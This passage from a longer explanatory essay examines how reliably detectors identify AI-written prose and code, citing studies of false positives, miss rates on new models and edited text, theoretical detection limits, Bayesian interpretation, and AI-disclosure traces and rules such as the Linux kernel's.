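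A detector's error rate can differ greatly from one setting to another. The GPT-2 detector flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the Reddit posts at a threshold of 0.5. Jabarian and Imas tested what appears to be the same detector, or a close variant, at the same threshold, and it flagged 95 per cent of their human passages.

### Why tests use old writing

Researchers usually measure false positives on texts from before ChatGPT. People almost certainly wrote these texts, so each one that a detector labels as AI can be counted as a mistake. When a detector flags a text from 2026, the flag may or may not be correct, and the author's denial can't settle the question because it is the claim the detector is supposed to check.

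Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested 1,000 American news articles published in November 2026. Pangram labelled 812 of them human and 188 AI. Carbon gave a different label to 0.5 per cent of the articles Pangram had labelled human and about 22 per cent of those it had labelled AI. The two had almost identical error rates on the older collection. Carbon may have missed AI articles, Pangram may have mislabelled human ones, or both. Nobody checked how the reporters had worked, so the figures show how often the two programs agree, not how accurate either is.

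Detectors can still help estimate how much of a large group of texts is AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, ran Pangram on web pages cited by four AI search engines and counted about 16 per cent as AI-generated. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human-written pages, far more than in the tests above, false positives would account for less than one of those 16 percentage points. The estimate is therefore probably not much too high, assuming that Pangram handles recent web pages about as well as old ones, though it doesn't show whether any particular page is AI-generated.

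That assumption is hard to test with old writing. People who read chatbot prose every day may pick up some of its habits, and new subjects bring new vocabulary. A detector may also do unusually well on old public texts because its developers trained it on them. Researchers could avoid these problems by watching volunteers write new texts without AI, although an essay written under observation may differ from one written at home over several weeks. For an existing disputed work, they need evidence from outside the text, such as dated drafts, an admission or a hidden phrase like those ICML used.

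## What does a "human-written" verdict from a detector prove?

A "human-written" label means only that the detector found too few of the features it learned to associate with AI. A person may have written the text, or an LLM may have written it in a way that the detector's training examples did not cover. How much the label supports a no-AI claim depends mainly on the detector's false negative rate, which for the best commercial detectors is close to zero on some kinds of AI text and above 90 per cent on others.

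### Plain requests and imitations

Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages for every author. For one, the model was given five of the author's passages and asked to write something new in the same style. For the other, it was given only a short request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". The table gives the share of AI passages that each detector missed.

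| AI text | Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 297 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Imitation of an author | 297 | 10.1% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Imitation, fiction only | 99 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitation, blogs only | 99 | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitation, science only | 99 | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors caught almost everything the models wrote from a plain request. They missed 10 to 18 per cent of the passages in which a model imitated an author. Most of these misses were in scientific writing, perhaps because its conventions leave less room for a model's usual style. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, though a sample that small gives only a rough rate. A "human-written" verdict is therefore better evidence for a short story than for a research article.

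Epoch AI counted a "mixed" label as a miss, since an LLM had written every word of these passages. For an editor who treats "mixed" as a warning, the miss rate on imitations falls to 6.1 per cent for Pangram and 8.8 per cent for GPTZero. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (about 4 per cent), 16 of them fiction. The test covered only one way of making AI text harder to recognise, and no human editor had revised any passage.

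### New models with new vocabulary

Developers train detectors on the output of existing models, but writers can switch to a new model on the day it comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how such switches affect detection in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 LLM versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced the abstract to bullet points and then expanded them into a new abstract, which expressed the human content in the model's wording.

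The researchers trained their own detectors on these rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts. A detector trained on the model it was judging typically caught 99.9 per cent of its rewrites. They then ran a more realistic test, using detectors trained only on a company's earlier models. Detection stayed above 85 per cent for 18 of the 20 versions they could test this way, but fell to 26.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer, a downloadable model that Meta released in August 2026. The detector used on Muse-Glimmer had trained on all of Meta's versions up to and including the previous one, Llama 4 Maverick. For Maverick itself, a detector trained on Meta's earlier models had caught 99.2 per cent of the rewrites.

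A change of vocabulary can have this effect because a detector learns which words the models in its training set use more often than people do. Suppose that "intricate" appears in 2 per cent of human abstracts and 20 per cent of AI ones. Finding the word then multiplies the odds of AI authorship by ten. If the next model uses it in only 2 per cent of abstracts, as people do, the detector will treat its absence from the rest as slight evidence of a human author. The new model may well overuse other words, but the detector was not trained to recognise them. A real detector combines many such features, and if enough of them change, the score falls below the threshold.

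To test this explanation, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of models used each word. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 when two models use every word equally often to 1 when they have no words in common. The further apart two models were, the worse a detector trained on one performed on text from the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two models that caused the collapses, also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. A simple detector that used only word frequencies failed at the same points. This is good evidence that vocabulary matters, but sentence structure and other features of the writing may have changed too, and a correlation can't separate their effects.

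A detector's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 2024, caught 86 per cent of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 per cent of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards. Detectors can fail on older models too. Those trained on OpenAI's three newest versions caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites, so an author who still uses an old model might pass a detector trained only on recent ones.

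Retraining solves much of the problem, since a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4 per cent of its rewrites. But covering every model at once is hard. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side and counted an abstract as AI-generated if any of them flagged it. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also wrongly flagged 11.9 per cent of the human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8 per cent, but missed about a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

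### A commercial detector on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also ran Pangram 3.3.2, the default version in September 2026. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02 per cent). The share of rewrites it missed varied by field.

| Field of the original abstract | Rewrites labelled fully human |
|---|---|
| Health sciences | 45.2% |
| Life sciences | 33.4% |
| Physical sciences | 31.4% |
| Social sciences | 26.5% |

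The differences between models were even larger. Pangram missed 6.5 per cent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8 per cent of those by Muse-Glimmer, which had been out for only a few weeks. The researchers scored the detector leniently, since they counted a rewrite as caught if Pangram labelled it "AI-assisted" and as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human.

The miss rates are far higher than the roughly 3 per cent of fully AI-generated texts that Pangram 4.1 missed in the test by Desai and colleagues. Part of the gap is probably because Pangram 4.1 is a newer version. Nakajima and Mizuno also used short scientific abstracts whose content came from humans, which give a detector less to work with than a whole article or story invented by an LLM. They tested no models from Anthropic or Google. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September, so the exact rates are already out of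 date, but its replacement will have the same problem whenever a company releases a model with a very different vocabulary.

A detector's verdict can change quickly with an update. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) had several models write counterparts to 100 human abstracts from 2010. Shortly after GPT-5.4 came out in March, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66 per cent of GPT-5.4's abstracts fully human. Version 3.3.2 did much better, presumably because Pangram had by then trained it on GPT-5.4's output. An editor can record which version produced a clean verdict and scan the text again a few months later, but this helps little if the book has already been published.

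### Mathematics and other languages

Detectors also miss more AI text when the writing is unlike most of their training examples. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took mathematical papers from before ChatGPT, removed a proof or a paragraph from each, and had an LLM write the missing passage from the rest of the paper. They then tested the detector Pangram 4 on passages by five leading models. When given text extracted from a PDF, a process that garbles formulas, Pangram labelled 69 per cent of the paragraphs but only 32 per cent of the proofs as AI or mixed. When given the typesetting code instead, it labelled 80 per cent of the paragraphs and 36 per cent of the proofs that way.

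Some of this shortfall came from the threshold. When Huang and colleagues lowered it until Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of their human passages, it caught 66 per cent of the proofs in extracted text. Their own detector, which examines an image of the page, caught 92 per cent at the same false positive rate. It had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of passages as those in the test, but the result shows that AI-written proofs contain recognisable signs. A clean Pangram scan of a proof is therefore rather weak evidence that a person wrote it, and even weaker evidence about who found the argument.

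A detector's accuracy also depends on the language of the text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period as AI-generated, but it caught just 71 per cent of the AI texts in a set of non-English benchmarks. A detector that rarely flags human writing can still miss more than a quarter of the AI text in languages other than English.

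### When an LLM has only edited the text

Many people who break a no-AI promise write a draft themselves and have an LLM improve it. Whether a detector flags the result depends on how much the LLM changes. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs polish them for grammar, flow and clarity, with instructions to preserve the content. They discarded any result more than 25 per cent longer than the original. The table shows how Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero labelled the polished reviews in the harder of the two test sets, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

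| Label | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.7% | 10.5% |
| Mixed | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |

All of these reviews would break a total ban such as ICML's Policy A, but Pangram would label three-quarters of them as human-written. GPTZero would label only about a tenth of them as human-written, but it also labelled 1 per cent of the untouched human reviews as AI, while Pangram labelled none of those as AI.

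Many conferences instead allow reviewers to polish their wording with an LLM but forbid them to have it supply the content. To enforce such a rule, organisers could ignore "mixed" labels and punish only reviewers whose work the detector labels "AI". Even then, they would punish about 3 per cent of the reviewers who had followed the rule. NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used an LLM only for polishing, that error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a polish-only rule with detectors. I think that is right if the detector's label alone decides the case, though a conference could still use the label to choose which reviews to investigate.

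An LLM asked to polish a review can also end up drafting part of it. When the researchers attached the paper, left out the instruction to preserve the content or set a generous word limit, the LLMs sometimes added new criticisms. Pangram labelled around 20 per cent of the reviews produced with these looser instructions as AI. A reviewer who only meant to tidy some sentences could therefore submit the model's criticisms without noticing.

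Heavier editing leaves more traces. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a University of Notre Dame study, used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash improved each abstract and also wrote a new one from the article itself. The table shows the share of the improved abstracts and of the new ones that Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero missed.

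| AI's task | Years of the originals | Pangram missed | GPTZero missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the abstract | 2013–15 | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| Improve the abstract | 2023–25 | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| Write a new abstract | 2013–15 | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| Write a new abstract | 2023–25 | 2.7% | 14.9% |

Between 20 and 62 per cent of the edited abstracts thus passed as human, depending on the detector and the period. Karr and colleagues worry more about the abstracts that were flagged. They treat this editing as a stand-in for help that universities permit, so they see the flags as a danger to honest students. However, they told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, without limiting it to grammar, and many teachers would consider that a rewrite. The looser instructions probably also explain why Pangram flagged at least 64 per cent of these abstracts but labelled only about a quarter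 of Saha and colleagues' polished reviews "AI" or "mixed".

The two detectors flagged none of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15. Of those from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent and GPTZero flagged 8.9 per cent. Pangram's rate was 2.1 per cent in chemistry and 26.6 per cent in theology. As with other recent texts, nobody knows which of these flags are mistakes.

Companies sell software that rewrites AI text to evade detectors, and it can work. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI rewrites through such software, no more than about 4 per cent still triggered either of the detectors they used. In Saha and colleagues' study, however, the detector Pangram labelled most of the disguised reviews as AI or mixed.

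### Whose ideas the text contains

A "human-written" label is even weaker evidence of where the ideas came from. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, asked 99 people to write short texts, some alone and some with an LLM, in an editor that recorded every change and every request to the model. The 362 texts they kept are unusual because the researchers know which words came from the LLM and what the writer had asked it to do. Human and AI wording alternated about 23 times per text on average, whereas in most other tests an LLM edits or generates a text in a single step.

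The researchers scored detectors with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses AI text or flags human text. Pangram scored 0.93 and GPTZero 0.91 at deciding whether an LLM had produced at least half of a text. When the detectors had to find only the AI-written sentences that contained a key idea or directly answered the question, Pangram's score fell to 0.44 and GPTZero's to 0.45. Both scored about 0.25 at finding AI sentences that came from any request other than one to polish the language.

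Neither company designed its detector for these last two tasks, and F1 tends to be lower when there are fewer sentences to find. Still, many AI policies depend on these distinctions. A detector that sees only the finished wording, and not what the writer requested, can't reliably distinguish a sentence that an LLM tidied from one whose idea came from an LLM.

### Could detection become impossible?

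If LLMs came to write exactly as people do, no detector could tell their texts apart. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this intuition into a mathematical limit. It uses two quantities. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen AI text than to a randomly chosen human text, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. TV (total variation distance) measures how different the two sources are. For any set of texts, compare the probability that an AI text belongs to the set with the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference that any set produces. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For every possible detector,

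AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, so even the best possible detector would do little better than guessing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which explains the mathematics, makes the same point using error rates. If half of all texts are AI-written, the lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV). When TV is 0.1, that is 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

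A related inequality, more useful to an editor, is that the share of AI text a detector catches can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV. With TV at 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector could catch at most 11 per cent of AI text. For it to catch 90 per cent at the same false positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

The limit itself is beyond dispute, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the assumption that more advanced LLMs write more like people, which reduces TV. Sadasivan and colleagues offered some evidence for this from GPT-2, whose larger versions came closer to human text. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only sequences of groups, which discards most of the word choices that a detector would use.

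The same inequality lets us estimate TV from a detector's results, since TV must be at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 AI passages written from plain requests and flagged none of the 495 human ones. TV for that kind of text must therefore have been close to 1, even with models far more capable than GPT-2. For scientific imitations, where Pangram caught 75 per cent, TV was still at least about 0.75, allowing for some sampling error. A low detection rate doesn't show that TV is small, because the detector may be a poor one for that text. A detector trained on Meta's older models caught almost none of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but they were easy to recognise after training on the right examples. Most of the failures described above therefore seem to come from gaps in training or badly placed thresholds, not from the theoretical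 limit.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit looks much less severe when a detector has more text. Suppose that 50 per cent of AI sentences and 40 per cent of human sentences contain some feature, and that the sources do not otherwise differ. For a single sentence, TV is 0.1 and the feature is nearly useless. In 400 independent sentences, we would expect the feature about 200 times if an LLM wrote them and 160 times if a person did, give or take about 10. A detector with a threshold of 180 would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

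More generally, they show that the number of independent samples needed to reach an AUROC of *A* is of the order of

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − *A*)).

Halving TV therefore roughly quadruples the amount of text the detector needs. As long as TV is above zero, detection is possible with enough text.

This reply is persuasive for a social media account with thousands of posts, which is one of Chakraborty and colleagues' own examples. It is less helpful for a single essay. At 20 words each, 400 sentences would be 8,000 words, and the sentences in an essay are not independent, because they share a subject, an author and often phrases. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, but *Who Wrote This?* points out that longer text guarantees a falling error rate only under further assumptions about how the two sources differ. The argument also assumes that all the text came from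 one source. If an LLM wrote one chapter of a novel, scanning the other thirty will not help to find it.

### How much a clean scan changes the probability

Bayes' rule combines a detector's error rates with the base rate of AI use among claimants. Let *b* be that base rate, *m* the share of AI text that the detector misses and *f* its false positive rate. After a clean scan, the probability that the writer used AI is

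*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose that 1,000 people claim to have used no AI and 200 of them are wrong, so the base rate of false claims is 20 per cent. Assume for simplicity that the detector never flags a human text. The 800 people whose claims are true all pass, and so do any of the other 200 that the detector misses.

| Share of AI text missed | AI users who pass | Honest writers who pass | Chance that a text with a clean scan involved AI |
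|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| 45% | 90 | 800 | 10% |
| 96% | 192 | 800 | 19% |

Epoch AI found that Pangram missed about 10 per cent of imitations. If 20 per cent of claimants had used AI, a clean scan at that miss rate would reduce the probability of AI use from 20 to 2.4 per cent. Pangram missed 45 per cent of rewritten health abstracts, and at that rate a clean scan only halves the probability. At 96 per cent, the miss rate for disguised text and for the detector that had never trained on Muse-Glimmer, a clean scan barely changes the probability. The result also depends on how many claimants used AI. If half of them had, a clean scan from a detector that missed 10 per cent would leave a probability of about 9 per cent.

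Someone applying this formula has to choose the right miss rate. A company's advertised rate usually comes from text that nobody tried to disguise, but people who make false claims have a reason to use methods that are hard to detect. Most groups of claimants will also include people who used AI in different ways. Suppose 100 of the 200 AI users had a chatbot write everything and the other 100 had one polish their own drafts. If the detector catches everyone in the first group but only 25 per cent of the second, 75 AI users pass along with the 800 honest writers. The probability of AI use after a clean scan is then 8.6 per cent, and all 75 cases are polished human drafts. That result is reassuring for a reader who objects only to machine-written books, but less so for one who wants no AI involvement at all.

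A clean result is also weaker evidence when the writer submits it, because the writer may have tried several detectors or revised the text until it passed. Even when an editor runs the scans, a second clean result adds less than the formula suggests if we treat the two as independent. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai all did worst on scientific imitations, so a text that one of them misses is probably more likely to get past the others.

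### How much a flag changes the probability

When the detector flags a text, the probability that AI was involved becomes

*b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A small difference in the false positive rate can matter a great deal. Suppose only 1 per cent of 100,000 claimants used AI, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those who did.

| False positive rate | AI users flagged | Honest writers flagged | Chance that a flagged text involved AI |
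|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 900 | about 20 | 98% |
| 4% | 900 | 3,960 | 19% |

Nakajima and Mizuno measured the lower rate for Pangram, and the higher is roughly what Epoch AI measured in its test of Originality.ai. Both detectors catch the same 900 people in this example, but at the higher rate about four in five accusations would be false. The lower rate is based on one mistake in 5,000 abstracts, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11 per cent, which would reduce the probability that a flag was correct from 98 to 89 per cent.

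## Can code be shown to be free of AI?

Bayes' rule applies to code just as it does to prose, but detectors make more mistakes on code, and their error rates vary more between tests. Projects that want to know whether a contribution involved AI therefore rely mostly on labels that coding tools or their users add, and on the contributor's word.

### Why code is harder to judge than prose

A programming language leaves its users fewer choices than English does. After `import numpy as`, for example, nearly every Python programmer types `np`. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) points out that human code is therefore highly predictable, as AI code is, so a detector that measures predictability has more trouble telling them apart.

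Many projects also run every file through a formatter, a program that rewrites spacing and line breaks to a standard layout and so removes personal habits. Programmers copy common patterns from manuals and from older files in the same project, and reviewers often insist that they do. Here are two invented functions:

```python
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
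```

```python
def count_words(text):
    """Return the number of words in the text."""
    words = text.split()
    return len(words)
```

A student, an experienced programmer or an LLM could have written either function. The tidy description in the second is weak evidence of AI, because programming courses teach students to write such descriptions and some projects require them. Functions this simple can be sensibly written in so few ways that two people working separately could produce identical ones.

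Many contributions are just as short. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) examined the history of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and found that the median fix changes six lines. Beale says Claude did the data analysis and wrote almost all of the paper. Six lines give a detector less evidence than the short Amazon reviews on which prose detectors made most of their mistakes.

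A single line can also contain both human-written and AI-generated code. A programmer might type `total = sum(` and accept the editor's suggestion of `item.price for item in basket)`. The finished file doesn't show which part the programmer typed.

### How detectors perform on code

Detectors designed for prose do not work well on code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them and found that all had significant difficulty with it.

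Detectors trained on code tend to work only on code like their training examples. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled 2 million code samples in nine programming languages, including the output of 77 models. They trained a range of detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and on other kinds of program, such as research code. The table gives the average macro-F1, the mean of a detector's F1 scores for human code and AI code.

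| Kind of program | Programming language | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | As in training | 0.63 |
| As in training | New | 0.42 |
| New | As in training | 0.20 |
| New | New | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the full test, slightly better than any detector that Orel and colleagues trained. A detector can do worse than guessing when it relies on a cue from its training that is misleading in other code. These detectors often treated explanatory words as a sign of AI, but people who write research code explain it at length in comments. Every detector wrongly flagged some of the same human programs, while each AI program was correctly identified by at least one detector. The researchers read those human programs and found no consistent AI-like habits.

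Orel and colleagues used standard methods and were not trying to build the best possible detector. In a second test, they trained detectors on all nine languages and added two kinds of code: code that a person and an LLM had produced together, and AI code designed to look human. These are the results for ModernBERT, the best detector.

| Who wrote the code | Labelled human | Labelled as involving AI |
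|---|---|---|
| Person | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| AI | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Person and AI | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| AI made to look human | 7.3% | 92.7% |

Suppose AI wrote 200 of a project's 1,000 contributions. At these rates, the detector would flag about 194 of the AI contributions and 186 of the 800 human ones, so almost half of the flagged contributions would be human work. But a "human" label would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

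That would make a clean result strong evidence for a no-AI claim, but only if the detector's miss rate were as low for code from models absent from its training data. In another of the researchers' tests, which involved identifying the model family behind each sample, ModernBERT correctly labelled 99.6 per cent of human code but also labelled 47.6 per cent of code from StarCoder models as human. StarCoder models were trained mainly on open-source code written by people, which may be why their output resembles human code. The benchmark includes no models from the latest generation.

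Detectors can also miss AI-generated code that is disguised as human work. In *Droid*, an earlier collection of more than a million samples, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) found that simple instructions to write more like a person defeated most detectors. Training detectors on a small number of disguised examples largely solved this, at least for the kinds of disguise in the collection.

Djire's test was much smaller. For each of 18 programming problems, it used one human solution and one solution from each of seven AI tools. Two specialised detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled almost every program as AI-generated, including all the human solutions. Their accuracy was still 50 per cent, because half of the programs in each comparison were AI-generated. The scores for GPTZero, the commercial prose detector, imply that it recognised only 3 of the 18 human solutions as human.

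Djire blames the failures on new models, which limit how long a detector stays useful. The evidence for that is weak here, because the tools that produced the AI solutions were about as old as the two specialised detectors. GPT-Sniffer was designed to recognise code from ChatGPT, one of the seven tools. A badly placed threshold would explain the results equally well.

Djire also asked eight general-purpose LLMs who had written each program. The best, GPT-5-mini, was right 76 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on which tool generated the AI code. It did much worse when Djire told it to consider the program's wording and purpose first, though the same instruction helped some other models. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 71 per cent of the time when the AI code came from ChatGPT and 33 per cent when it came from CodeWhisperer, Amazon's coding assistant. The strongest models of late 2026 may do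 better, as they do on prose.

### Estimating how much code AI writes

As with prose, a detector that is too unreliable to judge a single function can still help estimate how much code is AI-written overall. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate. The researchers collected human-written Python functions, mostly from 2018, before capable coding models existed. One LLM described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description alone. They used two models so that the AI version would do the same job as the original without copying its wording.

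They trained a classifier on these pairs and ran it on functions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, counting only those in which a programmer had changed more than 80 per cent of the lines. On functions held back from training, the classifier's AUROC was 0.964, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen AI function higher than a randomly chosen human one about 96 per cent of the time.

The researchers then corrected the total for the classifier's mistakes. If *d* is the share of functions that it flags, *t* the share of AI functions that it catches and *f* its false positive rate, the estimated share of AI-written functions is

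(*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

For example, if the classifier flags 90 per cent of AI-written functions, 10 per cent of human-written ones and 34 per cent of all functions, the estimated share written by AI is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30 per cent.

*Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) covers more than 30 million commits (saved changes to a project) by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. The earlier version gave lower figures for other countries at the end of 2024, from 24.3 per cent in Germany to 11.7 per cent in China.

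The correction works only if the two error rates also hold for new code. If the false positive rate in the example were actually 15 per cent, the same flags would imply an AI share of about 25 per cent. The classifier found almost no AI code in 2020, so it was not flagging much older human code, but programmers' habits may have changed since. It may also have missed code by other companies' models, making the estimate too low, because all its AI training examples came from three OpenAI models.

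The estimate also covers only Python functions in public projects. Some reports present it as broader, including a summary by the lead researchers' institute, Complexity Science Hub, headlined *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*. The estimate is also out of date, since the data end in 2024, before programmers widely adopted coding agents that carry out whole tasks.

### Traces that coding tools leave

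Coding agents often record their own involvement. *Agentic Much?* (2026) draws on a list of the traces that more than 50 agents leave. Some agents make commits under their own accounts. Others add a "Co-authored-by" line to the message that accompanies a commit. Many also use configuration files, which show that somebody set up the agent for the project but not which parts of the code it wrote. An invented commit message might read:

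```
Fix crash when the settings file is empty

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-2
Signed-off-by: Ana Lopez
```

The "Assisted-by" line discloses AI use. The "Signed-off-by" line means that Ana Lopez takes responsibility for the change and confirms that she has the right to submit it, not that she wrote it unaided.

These traces are good evidence that somebody used AI, since few people have a reason to forge them. Their absence proves little, because users can turn them all off in the agent's settings, and a programmer who copies code from a chatbot's web page leaves none. Agents also work through people's own accounts, so the name on a contribution is an unreliable guide to whether a person wrote it, as *AgenTag* (2026) notes.

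Some projects tell coding agents not to credit AI in their commit messages. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that agents read before they start work. Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.4 per cent forbade the agent to credit AI and 3.5 per cent required it. Disclosure was more often required than forbidden in pull requests, in which a contributor asks a project to accept a set of changes. Just under 6 per cent of projects with rules on pull requests required it and 1.9 per cent forbade it. A ban on credits isn't necessarily deceptive, since some maintainers just want short commit messages, but anyone who later searches the history will find no credit to AI.

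Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that a search for the configuration files of Cursor, an AI code editor, finds 28,909 projects but no individual commits. It also misses 32,941 pull requests that another dataset attributes to Cursor. The same search finds nothing by Claude Code, which leaves its traces in commits.

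Counts based on traces are therefore minimum figures. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects showed signs of coding agents by mid-October 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces in 17 per cent of pull requests in public AI research projects by mid-2026, up from none in early 2024.

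Agents also have habits that remain after somebody deletes the labels. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained software to identify which of five agents had produced each of 33,580 pull requests, with an F1 score of 97.2 per cent. OpenAI's Codex, for example, wrote multi-line commit messages in a distinctive way. But agents had written every pull request in the test, so the result doesn't show how often the method would misidentify a person's work as an agent's.

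### Declared use and actual use

Developers who mention AI often do so vaguely. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found that developers often named an AI tool but rarely said it had written part of the code. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) found outright admissions of AI use in only 156 of more than 200,000 projects, with 1,292 admissions in total.

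*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compared 11 quantum computing projects with 8 other scientific projects that use Python. The median share of pull requests that disclosed AI use in 2026 was 0.43 per cent in the quantum projects and 4.56 per cent in the others. All eight other projects asked contributors about AI on the pull request form, but only three of the quantum projects did, so the gap may reflect who was asked more than how much AI they used. One person can also distort these figures. In one project, half of all commits disclosed AI use, but one maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

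Even 4.56 per cent is far below the 29 per cent of functions that Daniotti and colleagues attributed to AI two years earlier. The two figures come from different projects and count different things, so the ratio between them doesn't measure concealment. However, *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026), which covers three successive groups of students on a design course, supports the idea of a gap between AI use and disclosure. AI use grew faster than explicit credit for it, and only a minority of students ever gave such credit.

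### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

For much of 2026, the Linux kernel required contributors to disclose AI use, but it then dropped the requirement. At a meeting in late 2025, its maintainers (the people who review and accept changes) agreed that contributors should disclose their tools and that a human must answer for every change. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin offered to document this agreement but did not commit to enforcing it. The resulting rule asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. A patch to the kernel's guide for contributors included the cautious warning that leaving out the line "may impede the acceptance of your work".

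Developers soon disagreed about what counted as assistance. One contributor to the mailing list described seven levels of help, from having an LLM write the whole change to learning something from the AI summary above Google search results. The contributor would add the line when an LLM had written the code, but not when it had only explored possible designs, helped find a bug or reviewed the finished work, because including those uses would put the line on almost every change.

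Others doubted that the rule could work. One person replying to a proposal to simplify it argued, "It's not possible to enforce it", because people can deny using an LLM and "there is no definite proof". This person believed that some people working on the kernel's memory management had already done so, but could not prove it. At least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting changes, according to the message accompanying Christian Brauner's patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026). A label could therefore be missing even when the contributor had been honest.

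Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, initially defended the rule. He found the labels useful and said he could ask people about missing ones: "if they lie, well, that's on them." The opposing patch, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), proposed deleting the rule. Its supporters said that the data were flawed and that nobody had explained what the data were for.

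By October, the critics could cite figures on how often the label was used. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of the 18,533 commits in a forthcoming Linux version had the label, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the rule.

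A missing label revealed little about whether AI had helped with a commit. Suppose that AI had helped with 40 out of 100 commits and that every label was accurate. Ten commits would have a label, and AI would have helped with 30 of the other 90. A missing label would therefore reduce the probability of AI help only from 40 to 33 per cent.

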